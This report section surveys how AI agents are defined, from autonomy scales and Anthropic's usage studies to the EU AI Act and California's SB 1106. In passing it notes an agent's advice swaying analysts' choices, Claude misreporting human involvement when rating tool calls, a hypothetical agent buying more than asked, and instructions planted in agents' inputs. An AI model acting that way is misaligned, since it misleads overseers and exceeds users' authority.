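Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and their scale shows where that control goes. The scale is easy to apply because each level corresponds to a recognisable piece of code. It is weakest at the top level, full autonomy, which they define as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", though their table of levels requires only that the model create and execute new code. By the table's wording, ChatGPT reached the top level in 2023, when it got a code interpreter, while an agent with a fixed set of tools that includes a credit card stays one level lower.

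Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from ability, so a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy without changing its model. In their example, a user asks an agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI, and the agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level. At the first level, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At the third, the agent does the research and asks which topics to pursue. At the fifth, it delivers a finished report that the user had no chance to influence.

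They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for advice has low autonomy and high agency. Mitchell and colleagues' scale doesn't capture this difference because it leaves out user approval. A coding agent is at the top step whether it asks before every command or never asks.

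The test that Feng and colleagues propose partly measures ability, which their scale was meant to leave out. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds more and more human involvement until the agent reaches a set score. An agent that succeeds alone is rated level 5. But a weak agent would fail the first round and be rated at a lower level, even if its developer had designed it to run alone.

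A user's official role may also be a poor guide to who makes the decisions. Feng and colleagues themselves worry about users who approve requests without reading them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with a coding agent. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour on questions with more than one reasonable answer. The analysts went with that option 86 per cent of the time. On a scale of formal roles, they would have counted as in charge of the analysis, even though the agent's advice largely determined the outcome.

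### Two definitions in use

Researchers who want to count agents, or observe them, can't wait for this debate to end. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index*, a public catalogue, used Chan and colleagues' four characteristics, and its compilers could also admit systems that did not strictly fit. For the next edition, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, turned degrees into a threshold. A system had to meet all four of these conditions:

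- **Autonomy:** at least level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where user and agent share the work.
- **Goal complexity:** at least three tool calls on its own, reliably, from a high-level request without step-by-step instructions.
- **Environmental interaction:** write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools.
- **Generality:** the ability to handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

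Each candidate also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without software engineering skills. It needed some sign of importance too, such as 10,000 web searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Of 95 candidates, 30 qualified.

Any minimum number of tool calls would be arbitrary, and a chatbot can easily reach three by searching the web for one answer. Requiring write access does more to exclude such chatbots. Staufer and colleagues treat web search in ChatGPT and Claude as mainly retrieval and summary, and distinguish it from agents that operate a browser. They worked from public documents and demonstrations and ran no experiments on the agents, so their judgments of what an agent does "reliably" rest largely on what developers chose to publish.

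The threshold determined which products to include, but Staufer and colleagues still needed scales to describe them. They put ChatGPT's agent at levels 2 to 4 and Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, at 4 to 5. Business platforms often had two ratings, because an employee may design an agent step by step at level 1 or 2 and then leave it to run at levels 3 to 5, with only an incoming email needed to start it.

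Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied what users let agents do. It defines an agent as any AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, a definition loose enough to apply to millions of interactions. The researchers followed whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They also examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls from other companies' software, which covered a much wider range of uses, but there they could see only one action at a time.

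In Claude Code, they measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. It rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that more capable models were not the only cause. Working time is also a rough measure, since a faster model does the same job in less time.

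Experience changed how people supervised the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. Because they still interrupted, they had not become mere observers on Feng and colleagues' scale, although the drop in approvals alone would look like a gain in the agent's autonomy.

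For the wider sample, Claude itself rated each tool call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. It classified 73 per cent of calls as having a human involved in some way and 0.8 per cent as irreversible. The first figure is probably too high, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, so the results are less informative about agents that shop or answer customers.

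Anthropic concluded that the model, the user and the product together determine an agent's autonomy. The product has since come to play a larger part. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that on most subscription plans an automated check would instead review actions, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. Neither scale of autonomy clearly covers approval by a program.

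The table below applies all four approaches to three systems. The verdicts and grades are this report's own. The coding agent in the table edits files, runs programs and lets its user choose how often it asks for approval. The chatbot is the hardest to classify because the structural test depends on whether the model can read the search results and decide to search again, which its user may never see.

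| Approach | Thermostat | Chatbot with web search | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook definition | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Model in a loop with tools | Not an agent | Agent only if the model can decide to search again | Agent |
| Profile: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | 1, 3, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 4, 2 |
| What the model controls | Off the scale, as it has no model | Step 3, or 4 if it can search again | Step 5 |
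| The user's role | Off the scale | Level 1 | Levels 2 to 4, depending on the settings |

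## Writing a definition for policy and law

A legal duty, such as keeping logs or asking before a purchase, either applies to a company or doesn't, so a statute about "AI agents" has to classify every system as an agent or not. A catalogue can instead give one product a range of ratings. In March 2026, Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in treaties, statutes or regulations. Existing laws mostly cover agents under broader terms such as "AI system".

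### Obstacles to a legal definition

Laws often set thresholds for things that vary by degree. A speed limit is somewhat arbitrary, but it works because everyone agrees on how to measure speed. CSET's four properties have no units and can't always be used to rank systems. A legislature could choose a single property, such as direct action, but it would still need a test that two inspectors would apply the same way.

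Legislators also have to decide who bears the duty, because the company that trains a model often isn't the one that turns it into an agent. Osmond and Jego describe a business that takes a freely downloadable model, builds a loop around it with LangChain, a software kit for such work, and connects it to a live database. The developer released a model that only produced text, and the business that made it an agent may know little about how the model behaves. A user can do much the same by connecting an email account to a product they've bought.

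Technical wording gives inspectors something definite to look for, but it goes out of date. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to achieve objectives. That definition would exclude an agent built on some later kind of model, even if it behaved similarly. Broader wording lasts longer but can cover devices as simple as a thermostat.

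"Agent" also has a legal meaning much older than computers. In law, an agent is a party with authority to act for another, the principal, such as an employee who orders stock for a shop. A contract the agent makes within that authority binds the principal. The contract can bind the principal even when the agent exceeds its instructions, if the principal gave the other party reason to believe the agent had authority. The agent owes the principal duties such as loyalty and care.

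Toner and her co-authors, who included four law professors, disagreed among themselves about applying agency law to AI. To see why the question is hard, suppose the user asks the shoe-returning agent to exchange one pair and it orders three. Agency law offers a court a useful test, which is whether the shop had good reason to think the user had authorised the order. But the law developed for parties that can owe duties and pay damages. Software can do neither, so a court that called it an agent would still have to find someone to pay. A court could instead treat the software as a tool and the order as the user's own, like one sent on a mistyped form.

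A statute about "AI agents" might lead courts to apply agency law when its drafters never intended that. The double meaning can mislead translators too. ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) is a law firm's note on AI agents, and "brokers" is apparently in the title because someone took "agents" in the commercial sense.

### The OECD's count

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, began by studying how people already use the terms. Its February 2026 working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, identifies the features that appear most often in existing definitions. The paper's headings come from the OECD's definition of an AI system.

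PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, an article on an advertising news site, gives some of the counts. All 18 sources mentioned objectives and outputs, while only four mentioned data or other input. Most definitions also included autonomy. Influence on the environment, adaptiveness and inference were common but not universal. (Darous, describing the same paper, puts the number of definitions at around ten.)

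The low count for input is a notable gap, because strangers can insert instructions into the material an agent collects as it works. The count is better at showing what agents share with other AI than what sets them apart, because its headings come from a definition of AI systems in general. Tool use, for example, has no heading of its own.

The OECD did include tools in its summary of AI agents. Its post about the paper, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed for specific goals. It uses "agentic AI" only for several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with little supervision.

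PPC Land reports that the paper also distinguishes four levels of "action autonomy", which might be more useful to a legislature. At the lowest level, the system only makes recommendations. At the second, it acts once a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the highest, it acts without human involvement. An inspector could check a system's level without judging how complex its goals are. But one product can be at several levels. ChatGPT's agent mode compares prices without approval but asks before it pays, so a rule based on these levels would work better for particular actions than for whole products.

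### The European Commission's answer

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a guidance page on the EU's main AI law, says that "AI agent" has no legal definition but that two existing definitions in the Act are sufficient. Article 3(1) defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose AI models, which include the LLMs inside most agents. The rules for both therefore apply to agents. For instance, transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents intended to interact with people or generate content.

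The Act does account for degrees of agency in one place. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk, a status that brings its developer extra duties. A vague standard causes fewer problems here because an authority decides each case, though developers are less able to predict the result.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, questioned whether the existing categories were enough and warned that the Act's definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions. The definition probably does cover a command that places an order, because the command influences a virtual environment. But his concern has some basis in the text, since a purchase isn't obviously a prediction, content,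 a recommendation or a decision, which are the outputs Article 3(1) gives as examples. The Commission also leaves some room for doubt. It calls its views preliminary and writes that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system.

Even if the Act covers every agent, its duties may not suit them. Osmond and Jego object that the Act relies on a system's "intended purpose" and on foreseeable misuse, but a developer can't foresee the steps an agent will choose. Their objection goes too far, since a developer doesn't need to predict each click to foresee that an agent with a credit card might buy the wrong thing.

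Their criticism of how the Act divides responsibility is stronger. The Act gives separate duties to the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it, but the business with the downloaded model does some of both. A deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, which solves part of this problem, but many agents are not high-risk.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) offers an approach that doesn't need a definition. It sorts deployments into nine categories and identifies the rules that the actions in each category trigger, from data protection to product liability. A company using this scheme doesn't have to decide whether its product is an agent, but it still has to review many laws.

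### One agent or several

An August 2026 table by Darous compares the terms that European public bodies use. It covers the Commission, three data protection authorities and CIANum, a French advisory council on AI and digital policy. The data protection authorities include the British ICO and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions.

| Body | "AI agent" | "Agentic AI" |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | A system that processes input from its environment and acts on it | Sometimes, a more sophisticated arrangement of several agents |
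| ICO | Software that carries out tasks with varying sophistication and autonomy | A language model or other foundation model combined with tools |
| AEPD | An AI system that uses language models to achieve objectives | One or more agents with different patterns of reasoning |
| EDPS | A single system that performs certain tasks autonomously | Several coordinated agents |
| CIANum | A program that uses AI models to make decisions or take actions | No separate meaning, but the term it prefers |

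Under the ICO's definitions, a robot vacuum cleaner that follows simple rules is an agent, and a single LLM agent that books flights is agentic AI. The AEPD's definition of an agent excludes the vacuum cleaner, and the EDPS's definition of agentic AI excludes the flight-booking agent. Darous concludes that institutions generally take agentic AI to mean several agents working together. The definitions only partly support this, because the AEPD's "one or more" allows a single agent and the ICO's requires only a model and tools. The OECD's distinction has nonetheless spread, and Inria (2026), the French computer science institute, repeats it.

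Osmond and Jego reject the requirement for several agents. They argue that a single system that has tools and pursues goals on its own is agentic, and that coordination is an advanced feature of some systems. They also warn that a definition limited to the most elaborate systems would create a safe harbour for simpler agents with the same tools.

Systems of several agents raise problems of their own, because agents can pass errors to one another and responsibility is harder to assign, but these systems already have a name, "multi-agent systems". The number of agents is also partly a design choice. A developer can divide a job among five copies of a model or give all of it to one copy in a longer loop, with the same permissions and much the same result. A rule that depended on the number of agents would give developers a reason to use the single copy.

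### California's SB 1106

Senator Christopher Cabaldon's SB 1106 began in February 2026 as a bill about data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* (2026) records that the California Senate passed it in that form on 19 May, by 39 votes to 0. In June, Cabaldon replaced the bill's contents with a definition of "agentic artificial intelligence", so the Senate's vote did not cover the definition.

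The new bill would have imposed few duties, mainly requiring the state's Office of Emergency Services to consider agentic AI when recommending responses to AI threats to critical infrastructure. But other laws can reuse a definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, notes that California's definition of AI had spread to 13 code sections within eighteen months of taking effect.

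The June draft covered only "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose output depends partly on chance. To count as agentic, a system also had to be capable of all three of the following:

- pursuing multistep or abstract objectives by breaking them into tasks or delegating them as it went along;
- taking actions, for example by running code, using external tools, making purchases or logging in to accounts;
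- "egressing the network or shell" of the AI system or its user. Network egress means sending data out of a network, and a shell is a program that runs typed commands.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, offered its support if the legislature changed the definition. It objected that "stochastic" described current language models and would exempt other agents that were just as risky. Regulators would also have to establish how stochastic a system was. The word might not even have covered every LLM agent, because developers can turn off most of the randomness in a model's output.

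CAIDP also objected to requiring all three capabilities. A system that acted by itself and used outside services would escape the law if it couldn't also leave its network. CAIDP argued that experts see agentic systems as showing one or more signs of agency to varying degrees, which is close to CSET's view. CAIDP also thought the references to network egress, purchases and logins were too narrow or likely to become outdated.

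CAIDP's alternative required a system to have at least one of three capabilities and "multiple coordinated AI agents". This fixed one gap, but it meant that a single agent with a credit card and full access to the web would no longer qualify.

The committee's analysis called the June definition "neither simple nor broad". It argued that the definition should be simple, so that businesses and courts can tell whether a law applies without studying a system's design, and broad, because legislators can narrow a broad term for a particular law more easily than they can widen a narrow one. It added that a durable definition "focuses on what a system does, rather than how it does ...". Osmond and Jego want nearly the opposite, a definition based on the loop and its tools.

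The analysis also suggested wording that began with a system "composed of one or more agents". This avoided the dispute over the number of agents but left "agents" undefined, so a court would still have had to decide what an agent was. The committee instead adopted a new definition from Cabaldon.

GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) reproduces the amended text of 2 July. The definition covers an AI system that can pursue multistep or abstract goals by dividing them into tasks or delegating them, adjust its behaviour to results without waiting for the user, and act in the world. It no longer includes the word "stochastic", and it now lists running code and making purchases as examples of action. The last example appears to be operating outside the system's own network, but the noun is missing after "operating outside its own". The amended bill also added agentic AI to an annual inventory of systems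 that state agencies use.

This text uses three of CSET's properties as yes-or-no conditions: goal complexity, independent planning and adaptation, and direct action. It excludes a system that only answers its user's direct requests and "lacks network egress or shell access".

The table applies the plain wording of each draft to two ordinary products to show how much the wording matters. One is a coding agent that edits files and runs programs on a computer with no network connection. The other is a chatbot that searches the web to answer questions.

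| Condition | Coding agent without network access | Chatbot with web search |
|---|---|---|
| June: stochastic | Yes, normally | Yes, normally |
| June: breaks down objectives | Yes | Only if it plans several searches |
| June: takes actions | Yes, it runs code | Yes, it uses an external tool |
| June: leaves the network or shell | Probably not | Yes, it sends out queries |
| **June result** | **Probably not agentic** | **Agentic if it plans several searches** |
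| July: breaks down goals and adjusts to results | Yes | Only if it plans and revises its searches |
| July: acts in the world | Yes, it runs code | Yes, if a search counts as using a tool |
| July: exclusion | Probably doesn't apply | Depends on the meaning of "or" |
| **July result** | **Agentic** | **Unclear** |

Under the June draft, a chatbot that only reads web pages could be agentic, while a coding agent that could delete all of a user's files probably was not, because it uses a shell but doesn't obviously leave it. The July text corrects this, since running code is enough to count as acting in the world.

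Whether a chatbot with web search is agentic under the July text depends on the phrase "lacks network egress or shell access", because the chatbot has network egress but no shell. If a system must lack both to be excluded, a chatbot that plans and revises its searches is agentic. If lacking either one is enough, the chatbot is exempt as long as it only responds to direct prompts. Cabaldon could have removed the ambiguity by writing "lacks both".

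The privacy committee approved the bill 12–0 on 1 July, and it moved to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost of legislation. That committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) lists SB 1106 among the bills due for a decision on 13 August. The California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026) records the outcome as "Held in committee and under submission", which normally means that a bill has failed for the session. The summary gives no reason, and the July analysis had listed no opposition. CAIDP had expected SB 1106 to be the first state or federal law in the US to define agentic AI. The two-year session has since ended with no sign of a later vote, so California would need a new bill.
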